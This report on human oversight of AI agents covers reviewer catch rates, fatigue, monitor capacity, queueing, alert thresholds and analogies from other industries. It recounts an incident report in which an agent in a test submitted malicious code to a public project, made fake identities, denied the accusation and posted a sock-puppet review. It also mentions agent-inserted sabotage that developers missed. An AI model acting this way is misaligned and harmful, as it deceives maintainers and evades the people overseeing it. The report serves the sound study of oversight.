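In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry one out badly, and a flowchart shows the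 sequence more prominently than how well each step was done.

The third study compared the original display with a new one that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the entire gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old one.

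The new display also made people more confident in their mistakes. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that the display's green tick marks contributed. The display ticked off a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong.

Other experiments have found that supervision helps but has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate users, for example with boxes already ticked. Supervision helped to avoid the traps, but people's attention narrowed and their mental load increased. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent in a study of 48 people. When oversight centred on a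 plan, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. Reviewing a plan seems to work mainly by preventing problems, so monitors still need to be able to recognise problems while the agent works.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) blames many of these failures on the design of agents and argues that the problem grows with use. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so users fall back on quick, habitual judgements. Meanwhile, they do less of the underlying work and lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake. The paper describes this effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument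 builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then review the agents' work even less carefully. No experiment has yet measured this loop in deployed agents.

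Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives users a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to catch up. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary but don't think they will solve the problem alone, because explanations can create unjustified trust, as the new display for Magentic-UI appears to have done. They therefore want deployers to change working practices too, for instance by scheduling breaks and having people regularly do the underlying task without AI.

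The evidence supports the criticism of design better than the claim that using agents erodes skill. Dissanayake and her co-authors found that people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, which fits neither steady adaptation nor steady decline. But the study relied on 36 people reporting their own experience, so researchers would need to follow the same monitors for months to settle the question.

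### An attack that people stopped

People sometimes catch harmful actions even when an agent is trying to deceive them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval.

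According to SC Media, Sinan Can Demir, who had no part in the test, warned the project's maintainer that the code contained malware. A diagram reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the agent denied the accusation and used a second account to post a supportive review, timed to look independent. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused this one.

These reviewers had advantages that a monitor at a busy firm may lack. The code could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, so nobody had to decide in seconds. People could test the code as well as read the agent's description of it, and one suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. The maintainer had not asked the agent for the change, so refusing it did not delay the maintainer's own work.

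The institute's own staff, by contrast, were not watching the agents in real time. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July and was discovered when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff then shut down the runs within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The incident shows that people can stop a deceptive agent, but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many similar attempts have gone unnoticed.

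### Speed, evidence, expertise and fatigue

Participants in the silent-defect study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't establish that slower review is better. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time without typing, 62% against 43%, which suggests they did more reading and thinking. Yet users of the new Magentic-UI display worked faster without missing more errors. A minimum review time would therefore be a weak safeguard, since a monitor could spend it rerunning the same uninformative example.

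Participants in the silent-defect study usually understood the defect and fixed the code once they had produced a result that exposed it. In most of the failures, they had not tested what was wrong. A deployer can help by giving monitors a safe way to test commands and a list of what the automatic tests leave out. A tidier summary of the agent's own account is less likely to help, because it can repeat the agent's mistake more convincingly.

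Expertise in the work itself seems to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But expertise helps little when the reviewer approves requests automatically. Anthropic's testers were professionals, and 86% of them approved a plainly dangerous command.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers catch less as they tire. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so part of the drop may be due to who was still reviewing rather than to fatigue.

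In the silent-defect study, people succeeded in 10 of 36 attempts in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They saw their first-round results between rounds, and afterwards they checked about as often but chose better things to check. A visible failure may also have made them more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people made those 11 attempts, so the contrast is tentative.

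The invented firm's assumed catch rate of one half therefore looks optimistic. The reviewers who caught that large a share were judging sets in which at least a third of the items were wrong, whereas only 9% of the firm's flagged actions are harmful. If its monitors did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one of the 8.3 harmful actions flagged each day. Each review would still prevent about $64 of loss on average for about $5 of a monitor's time, so the firm would have good reason to continue. But its monitors would also approve actions that cause nearly $36,000 of avoidable loss a day.

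## How many flagged actions one person can review

The invented firm's automatic check sends its two monitors about 88 flagged actions a day. A firm can calculate whether its monitors have time to review that many actions carefully, but it has to test whether they can stay attentive through all of them.

### Calculating capacity

The calculation starts with how long a careful review takes, which depends on the type of action. A monitor needs only seconds to judge a command that lists files, but has to open and read a script before approving a command that runs it. A firm should therefore time reviews of each type separately, on a day when nobody is waiting for an answer, and check that the timed decisions were right.

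The study *Implantable cardiac monitors* measured how quickly people review recordings of suspicious heart rhythms, which devices under patients' skin send to a hospital. Nine reviewers at five sites inspected 1,972 recordings at an average of 105 an hour, or 34 seconds each. A hundred patients produce about 40 recordings a day, which would take about 23 minutes to review at that rate. But the rate ranged from 27 an hour at one hospital to 150 at another, so the same 40 recordings would take 89 minutes at the slowest site and 16 at the fastest. A manager who planned by the fastest site's rate would badly overload reviewers at the slowest. The rates also don't show whether the faster reviewers missed more.

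Suppose that half of the invented firm's flags take one minute to review and half take five, an average of three. Each monitor works eight hours but spends two of them on breaks, handovers, reports and training. The remaining six hours, or 360 minutes, allow 120 reviews a day, so the two monitors have a capacity of 240:

capacity = number of monitors × usable minutes ÷ average minutes per review.

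The result depends heavily on the mix of actions. If three-quarters of the flags took five minutes, the average review would take four minutes and capacity would fall to 180, even if the monitors worked just as hard.

The firm's 88 flags would use 37% of its capacity. A cruder check that sent 1,000 flags a day would create 50 hours of review and require at least nine monitors. This is one reason to consider capacity when choosing the alert threshold.

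### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

Two monitors with a combined capacity of 240 flags a day could review that many without delay only if a flag arrived every 90 seconds and every review took exactly three minutes. In practice, flags arrive irregularly, and monitors can't use their free time during a lull to review flags that arrive in the next rush.

Queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins. Let S be the average review time and u the share of capacity in use. If flags arrive at random during the usable hours, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long, then

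average wait with one monitor = S × u / (1 − u)

average wait with two monitors sharing a queue = S × u² / (1 − u²).

With two monitors and three-minute reviews, the firm's waits would be as follows.

| Flags a day | Share of capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 37% | 28 seconds |
| 120 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 192 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 216 | 90% | 13 minutes |
| 228 | 95% | 28 minutes |

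Going from 192 flags to 228 adds 19% to the work but makes the wait about five times as long. These waits are long-run averages. If the monitors started each day with an empty queue, the day would usually end before waits grew as long as those in the bottom rows, but they could grow that long if unreviewed flags carried over from the day before.

The formulas also assume that flags arrive independently, but agents' flags often won't. One wrong setting can lead many agents to attempt the same forbidden action within minutes. Suppose 20 extra flags arrive at once, and the two monitors can clear 40 flags an hour between them. On a day with 88 ordinary flags, which arrive at about 15 an hour, the monitors clear the backlog in about 47 minutes. On a day with 216 ordinary flags, which arrive at 36 an hour, clearing the same backlog takes five hours.

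While flagged actions wait for review, agents sit idle and the people who need their work complain, so monitors have a strong reason to hurry. If they cut the average review from three minutes to two on a day with 216 flags, the average wait would fall from 13 minutes to about one. A manager who looked only at waiting times would think the problem was solved.

Rushing reviews can cost the firm more than hiring another monitor. The firm's flagged actions put about $41,500 a day at stake, so each percentage point of the catch rate is worth about $415. A third monitor at $500 a day would cover that cost by preventing a drop of just over one point. The firm might reasonably plan to use no more than 70% of its capacity, or 168 flags a day. At that level, a flag waits on average about as long as a review takes, and the monitors can handle some sudden increases in flags.

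### Slides in a cytology laboratory

Firms could consider borrowing numerical limits from other kinds of monitoring. In cytology, technologists examine cells under a microscope for signs of disease, such as cervical cancer. US federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, which is an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target, according to the wording reproduced by ASCT (2012), a professional society for cytotechnologists. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each technologist based on their performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

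The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, gives a lower maximum of 80 gynaecological slides and reduces it proportionally for people who spend part of the day on other duties. The firm's calculation likewise subtracts time for breaks and reports.

Automation made the slide count harder to interpret. In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a device that selects parts of a slide for a person to examine, and limited its users to 200 slides a day. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a rival device received a limit of 170 five years later. Regulators then told laboratories to weight slides by the work involved. As CDC (2012) explains, a slide counts as half if the technologist examines only the parts the machine selected, as one if they examine the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if they do both. The weighted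 total may not exceed 100. Someone who checks the selected parts of 90 slides and then examines 30 of them in full has a weighted total of 75.

The cap of 100 seems to come more from law than from measurements of when technologists begin to miss cancers, and reviewing a slide is not much like reviewing a command. At the same pace, the firm's monitors would review 75 actions in six hours instead of 120, but no evidence shows that 75 is the right number for them. The personal limits have a better basis, because supervisors must tie them to measured performance. A firm could copy these limits directly, along with the weighting. A flag that a monitor can settle from one highlighted line should use less of the daily allowance than one that requires reading a whole script.

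### X-ray images at airports

Airports in the European Union limit how long screeners review images without a break, rather than how many images they review. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop reviewing them for at least 10 minutes. The rule applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but not this rule.

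The evidence for a limit of exactly 20 minutes is weak. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the limit probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance and did not originate in research on X-ray images. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* describes an earlier simulation in which screeners worked for an hour with or without breaks. Neither group's detection performance declined, but the breaks reduced distress.

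Buser and her colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an international airport. They compared 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour with 19 who kept to the usual 20 minutes. The screening system inserted images of prohibited items into X-rays of real bags, a form of seeded test. The screeners with longer sessions detected a steady share of these items when the workload was low or average. When it was high, they sped up and detected fewer as the session went on. The paper also cites an earlier airport study that found a similar pattern. When screeners there handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they detected 94% of the inserted items at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

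Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. But their trial may make long sessions look safer than they are, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. Sessions in the longer group averaged about 35 minutes, so the data from the later minutes came disproportionately from people who still felt alert.

At 44 flags each, the firm's monitors would get one about every eight minutes of usable time, so they would not be reviewing continuously. If the queue never emptied, a similar rule, such as reviewing for 20 minutes in every 30, would make more sense. That would leave at most 5 hours and 20 minutes of review in an eight-hour day, enough for 106 three-minute reviews. The more useful lesson from the airport studies is that the effects of workload and time on task combine. A monitor who can work safely for an hour at a gentle pace may need a break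 much sooner during a burst of flags.

### Alarms in a control room

Process plants, such as refineries, manage how often alarms reach each operator. By the benchmarks usually quoted from the industry guides EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, and about two in that time is the most an operator can manage. These are rules of thumb for normal running, and they don't come from tests of how many harmful AI actions people catch.

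The benchmarks give only a rough comparison, because a plant alarm is supposed to require a response, such as closing a valve, which may take longer than approving or refusing a command. The firm's monitors would each receive about 1.2 flags every ten minutes, which is between the two benchmarks. At their full capacity of 120 reviews, they would each receive 3.3, well above both. Measuring the rate over ten minutes shows bursts that a daily total hides, which would be useful for agent review even if the benchmarks themselves don't apply.

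### Patients watched by one technician

In many hospitals, a technician or nurse watches screens showing the heart signals of patients elsewhere in the building. Veeva's *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*, a trial registration, gives a range of 16 to 72 patients per watcher, depending on the hospital.

*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) describes a randomised laboratory trial that tested part of this range. In the trial, 42 technicians and nurses each watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours, while making phone calls and keeping records as they would at work. At some point, a simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. Participants took longer to report it as the number of patients rose. Those watching 48 patients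 failed to report it within 20 seconds significantly more often than those in any other group.

The trial had only about eight people at each level, too few to locate a precise limit between 40 and 48. But the largest workloads in real hospitals are 50% higher than the one that produced the most failures. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) later simulated dangerous rhythms in working hospital units. Responses again slowed as the nurses' perceived workload increased, and experience made no difference to response times.

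Of the four comparisons, this is the closest to watching several agents live, because the watcher divides attention between many streams and a late response can be useless. But the figure of 40 patients does not carry over to agents, because ventricular fibrillation has a recognisable shape on the screen, whereas a harmful command may look like any other. The trial is a reason to test how delay grows with the number of agents, but it is weak evidence of where the limit would be.

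### Running several agents and checking them

Developers already run several coding agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their research organisation who did so regularly. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran two to four. One person handed small, separate jobs to as many as 20 cloud sessions. Even with the usual number of sessions, people forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or discovered that one had been waiting for an answer.

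The researchers built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, logs each session and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. They tested it on 16 developers, who each spent 20 minutes on one small project with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it. Most were fairly new to running agents in parallel.

With the tool, the average peak number of agents in use rose from 2.3 to 3.3, and developers completed tasks 63% faster. The number of agents they thought they could comfortably supervise in future rose from 2.6 to 4. They also reported being much better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed help. Their ratings of how well they could control and redirect the agents hardly changed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

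The task did not require anyone to review code or merge it into a larger project, so four is only the number of agents these developers felt able to keep running during short tasks. They might have been able to check the work of fewer. Asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference. Some said the summaries made them think less hard about the work or inspect it less deeply. A dashboard can show a monitor which agent has stopped without helping the monitor judge whether a busy agent is doing something harmful.

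Reading speed is another reason to separate the two numbers. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), while an average adult reads about 5. An agent that wrote without pausing would therefore produce text six to nine times as fast as one person could read it. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage an agent had inserted, most often because they had hardly reviewed the code.

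Long tasks may reduce the number further. Dhanorkar interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, who mostly gave their agents fairly small tasks. This made the work easier to review afterwards, and the developers didn't have to watch it live. Someone who checks the result of a day-long task has to reconstruct far more of what the agent did.

The number of agents one monitor can cover depends mainly on how many actions the monitor must review. Suppose the invented firm's 20,000 daily actions come from 100 agents, each taking 200. Reviewing every action for three minutes would take ten hours a day per agent, so a monitor with six usable hours could not keep up with even one. But the automatic check flags only 0.44% of actions, which leaves about 2.6 minutes of review a day per agent. At 70% of capacity, one monitor could handle the flags from about 95 agents.

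Saying that this monitor had checked 95 agents would be misleading, because a person would have looked at less than 1% of their actions. Across the firm, the check misses 1.7 harmful actions a day. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so overseers have to decide which agents deserve scrutiny. A deployer that reports how many agents each monitor supervises should also report what share of those agents' actions a person sees.

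### Testing whether the catch rate holds

No published study appears to have measured how many agent actions a person can review in a day before the catch rate falls. The nearest evidence is the fall in catches among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, but it is ambiguous. The firm's figure of 120 reviews is therefore only the number a monitor has time for, and monitors may start to miss more long before they reach it.

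*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, advises deployers to set a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period of time. It doesn't propose a number, but it lists measures to track, including the age of the oldest request, the time spent on each review, how often reviewers overrule the agent and how many seeded errors they detect. Seeded errors matter most because the other measures can look good even when reviewers approve everything.

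The firm could compare days when its two monitors review 44 flags each with days when they take turns reviewing all 88 while the other does different work. If managers chose the days at random, differences in the agents' work would be unlikely to distort the result. They should also compare mornings with afternoons and quiet hours with busy ones, because a daily average can hide hours when reviews are worse.

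A small firm would need about 170 seeded tests at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level. In the airport trial, about 2% of the images shown to the longer-session group contained an inserted item. At that rate, the firm would run about two seeded tests a day, and testing each workload would take around four months. Running more tests a day would shorten this, but the measured catch rate would then probably be too high because of the low-prevalence effect.

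Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answer, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. This helps distinguish overload from other problems. If reviewers recognise a harmful command when they have half an hour but approve it on a busy afternoon, the firm should reduce their load. If they approve it either way, fewer flags will not help much, and the firm should improve their training or the information they see.

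## Where to set the alert threshold

The alert threshold is the risk score above which an automatic check flags an action for a monitor. With a lower threshold, the check flags more of the harmful actions that would otherwise run without anyone seeing them, but it also sends monitors many more harmless ones to read.

### When one action is worth a review

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss it would cause, r the monitors' catch rate and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the firm pays c, and the monitor still misses a share 1 − r of the harmful actions, so the expected cost is c + (1 − r) × p × L. Reviewing is cheaper than not reviewing when

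p × r × L > c.

The break-even probability is c / (r × L). If a review costs the invented firm $5 (c), its monitors stop half the harmful actions they see (r) and each loss is $5,000 (L), the firm should flag any action with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If the monitors stopped only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the break-even probability would rise to 0.74%. Each review is worth less when reviewers are weak, so sending them more actions is a poor way to compensate.

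The break-even probability also depends on the loss. It is 2% for an action that could cost $500 and 0.002% for one that could cost $500,000, so a single cut-off for all actions will be wrong for many of them. The firm also has to translate risk scores into probabilities, because a score of 60 out of 100 rarely means a 60% chance of harm. It can do this only by checking what share of past actions with each score turned out to be harmful.

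The cost of a review includes any losses the review causes, as well as the monitor's time. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* gives the example of a steam railway that could prevent fires by spending $35,000 a year on electrification, but would lose $210,000 in profits from steam enthusiasts, bringing the full cost to $245,000. If a review at the firm takes $5 of a monitor's time and holds up $15 of other work, c is $20 and the break-even probability is 0.8%.

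This rule is the Hand formula, B < P × L, applied to one action. The burden B is the cost of the review, c. Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that P should be the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of injury, because reasonable precautions rarely remove the whole risk. A review with catch rate r lowers the probability of harm from p to (1 − r) × p, a reduction of p × r, so the formula becomes c < p × r × L. In the barge case, the Second Circuit in effect assumed that a dutiful bargee had a catch rate of 100%. No study supports that assumption for people reviewing AI agents.

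A firm that follows the rule can still lose in court. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes how McDonald's served coffee hot enough to burn skin within seconds. The company argued that cooler coffee would burden its average customer more than it helped, but the jury still found it negligent. Weil adds that even small errors in applying the formula, equally likely in either direction, can substantially distort how much care people take. A firm may owe the whole loss if it falls just short of the standard and nothing if it is just past it. A firm that cannot predict a court's estimate of p therefore has reason to flag some actions below its own break-even point when outsiders would bear the harm.

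### Why more flags can mean fewer catches

The rule treats the catch rate r as fixed, but r probably falls as monitors receive more flags. They have less time for each flag, they tire, and a smaller share of the flagged actions is harmful. Anthropic's testers, for instance, stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands late in long sessions, although fatigue may not be the only reason.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, that a records system showed to 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference,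 and their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The number of alerts people face at once therefore seems to matter more than their total amount of work.

*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Clinicians were less likely to act on reminders about diabetes drugs when other alerts appeared in the same visit. But a clinician may be right to ignore a reminder, and the most common complaint in the clinicians' comments was that they disagreed with the guideline behind it. These studies measure how often people respond to alerts, and the share of correct responses could have changed differently.

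Reviewers of AI agents' code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared people's earliest reviews of agents' proposed code changes with their latest. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. With each reviewer weighted equally, the approval rate rose less, from 30.5% to 36.6%, which suggests that the busiest reviewers changed most. The agents' code may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for review that has become a reflex, and they warn that it can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure reveals it.

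If the catch rate falls with the number of flags, each new flag has a cost that the simple rule leaves out. Suppose the monitors already receive H harmful actions a day, and one more flag lowers their catch rate by d. The new flag adds p × r to the expected number of harmful actions they stop, but it takes away d × H from the rest. The firm should then flag the action only if

p × r × L > c + d × H × L.

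The last term is the harm that monitors would have stopped if they had not been busy reviewing the extra flag. Flagging more actions increases total catches only while the number of harmful actions flagged grows proportionally faster than the catch rate falls. Past that point, flagging more actions lets more harm through, even if reviews cost the firm nothing.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

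Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this effect for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge. For example, installing a software package can be harmless or dangerous, and deleting a folder of downloaded packages looks alarming but is routine. Fixed rules scored the clear actions, and an AI model gave the unclear ones a risk score from 0 to 100. Turan then varied the score above which a reviewer would see an action.

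In the first version of the model, the reviewer never made mistakes. The penalty was 1 point for a needless flag, 5 for failing to flag an action that needed approval, and 50 for failing to flag one that should have been blocked. Flagging almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. The automatic check could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme penalty would have given a different result.

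Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with a simulated one who tires. This reviewer judges the first C actions perfectly. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With C set at 25, the reviewer is right half the time by the 50th review and one time in five from the 65th onwards. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through because either the check did not flag them or the tired reviewer approved them.

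| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share of actions to flag | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the check flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three versions, flagging everything was worse than flagging about two-thirds. But the experiment had no human reviewers, and Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data and says the result follows from that choice. The simulation therefore shows that such a limit is possible and how it would work, but gives no evidence of where real reviewers reach it.

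The best rates, 64% to 72%, also come from an unusual set of actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous. At the invented firm, only one action in 2,000 is harmful. If the firm flagged 64% of its actions, its two monitors would receive 12,800 flags a day and have about three seconds for each.

Turan also had an AI model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the 125 actions as each of them. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. If they also disagree about what counts as risky, a firm can't estimate p until it has decided which outcomes it wants to prevent. The invented firm has an easier task than most because it can confirm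 a $5,000 loss afterwards.

The idea of a reviewer who gets tired comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Their system decides whether an AI model or a human expert should classify each image, based partly on how many images the expert has already handled. It can send hard images to the expert while the expert is fresh and keep more of them for the model later. The system was more accurate than earlier ones that assumed constant human performance, but its experts were simulated too. In one version, their accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, and then falls towards 70%.

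Under this approach, a firm would tighten the threshold as the day goes on, letting more actions through in the afternoon. The simulated experts do not recover until the next session, but people in vigilance experiments recover after a break, so giving a tired monitor a short rest may be better than tightening the threshold.

### The firm's three thresholds

Suppose the invented firm has a less accurate automatic check than the one described earlier and is considering three thresholds. Its two monitors together have 720 usable minutes a day. The catch rates below are assumptions chosen to show how the trade-off works. The two higher rates are well above what Anthropic's testers achieved.

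| Threshold | Flags a day | Harmful actions flagged | Minutes available per flag | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 6 | 7.2 | 70% | 4.2 |
| Middle | 400 | 8 | 1.8 | 55% | 4.4 |
| Loose | 2,000 | 9 | 0.4 | 15% | 1.35 |

If the firm assumed that its monitors would always stop 70% of the harmful actions they saw, it would choose the loose threshold and expect to stop 6.3 a day. It would actually stop 1.35, fewer than a third as many as with either of the other thresholds. The check might still look excellent in a report that covered only the check, because it would flag nine of the ten harmful actions.

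The gains and losses are much closer when the firm moves from the strict threshold to the middle one. The move adds 300 flags a day, two of which are harmful. At a catch rate of 55%, the monitors stop 1.1 of those two, which prevents $5,500 of loss. But they stop 0.9 fewer of the six harmful actions that the strict threshold already flags, which costs $4,500. The net gain is $1,000 a day, or $3.33 for each extra flag. If holding up an agent's work costs more than that on average, the firm should keep the strict threshold.

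Two monitors can do only 240 three-minute reviews a day, so they would have to rush at the middle threshold. Suppose two more monitors cost $1,000 a day in total and restore the catch rate to 70%. The four would stop 5.6 harmful actions a day instead of 4.4 and prevent another $6,000 of loss. By the Hand formula, a firm that refused to hire the extra monitors would be careless if the losses fell on other people.

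The firm should also evaluate each hire separately, since the first may provide most of the benefit. If a third monitor raised the catch rate to 65% and a fourth raised it to 70%, the third would prevent $4,000 of loss and the fourth $2,000. Each would cost $500, so both would be worth hiring. A fifth who added one percentage point would not be, because that would prevent only $400 of loss.

If each harmful action cost $500 instead of $5,000, the two extra monitors would cost $1,000 and prevent only $600 of loss. They would break even at about $833 per harmful action. The next table adds the monitors' wages to the cost of every harmful action that gets through, including those the check never flags. It assumes that 20 monitors could keep the catch rate at 70% with the loose threshold, because they would have as much time per flag as four monitors have with the middle threshold.

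| Threshold | Monitors | Daily cost if each loss is $5,000 | Daily cost if each loss is $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | $30,000 | $3,900 |
| Middle | 2 | $29,000 | $3,800 |
| Loose | 2 | $44,250 | $5,325 |
| Middle | 4 | $24,000 | $4,200 |
| Loose | 20 | $28,500 | $11,850 |

With $5,000 losses, four monitors and the middle threshold are the cheapest combination. The firm could miss it by choosing the staffing and the threshold separately. Loosening the strict threshold without hiring would bring almost no benefit, and there would be little reason to hire while keeping the strict threshold, since two monitors already have over seven minutes for each flag. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* says that a claimant can likewise argue that a defendant should have taken two precautions together, even if neither would have been worth its cost alone.

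### Testing below the threshold

A firm can check its threshold by having someone review a sample of the actions that fall just below it, a method called below-threshold testing. Suppose the firm uses the strict threshold and samples 30 of the 300 daily actions that fall between the strict and middle thresholds. Over 20 working days it would review 600 actions and expect to find four that were harmful, a rate of 0.67%. That is above the simple break-even probability, which is 0.14% at a catch rate of 70%, so the firm would learn that it was leaving out actions worth reviewing. It would then have to decide whether to hire more monitors, because giving the extra flags to its current two would help little.

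The test is much less informative where harm is rarer. Between the middle and loose thresholds, only one action in 1,600 is harmful, so a sample of 600 would probably contain none. Below-threshold testing also doesn't find harmful actions that the check scored very low, so a firm needs random audits to find those.

### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank used below-threshold testing for years and then ignored what it found. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and large ones use software to select transactions for investigators to review. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces the reporting rules, and its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank ran this system.

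From at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It capped alerts from the six of its 22 rules that generated the most. The caps allowed the bank to employ fewer investigators. In 2012, it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 people to investigate alerts. One employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts worked depended increasingly on staffing alone, and called this a risk.

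Starting in 2007, the bank had investigators examine samples of transactions just below the caps. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives a range from just over 25% to 80%. A report doesn't prove a crime, but 50% is a very high rate for transactions that the bank had otherwise decided not to examine. By comparison, about 9% of the flags from the invented firm's original check are real.

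Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme had already warned the chief compliance officer in December 2009 that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin", and that a regulator could easily argue that the test results showed a need for more reviews. In April 2012, the bank stopped the testing and kept the caps. According to FinCEN, it did so because the tests showed that it was failing to address a continuing problem.

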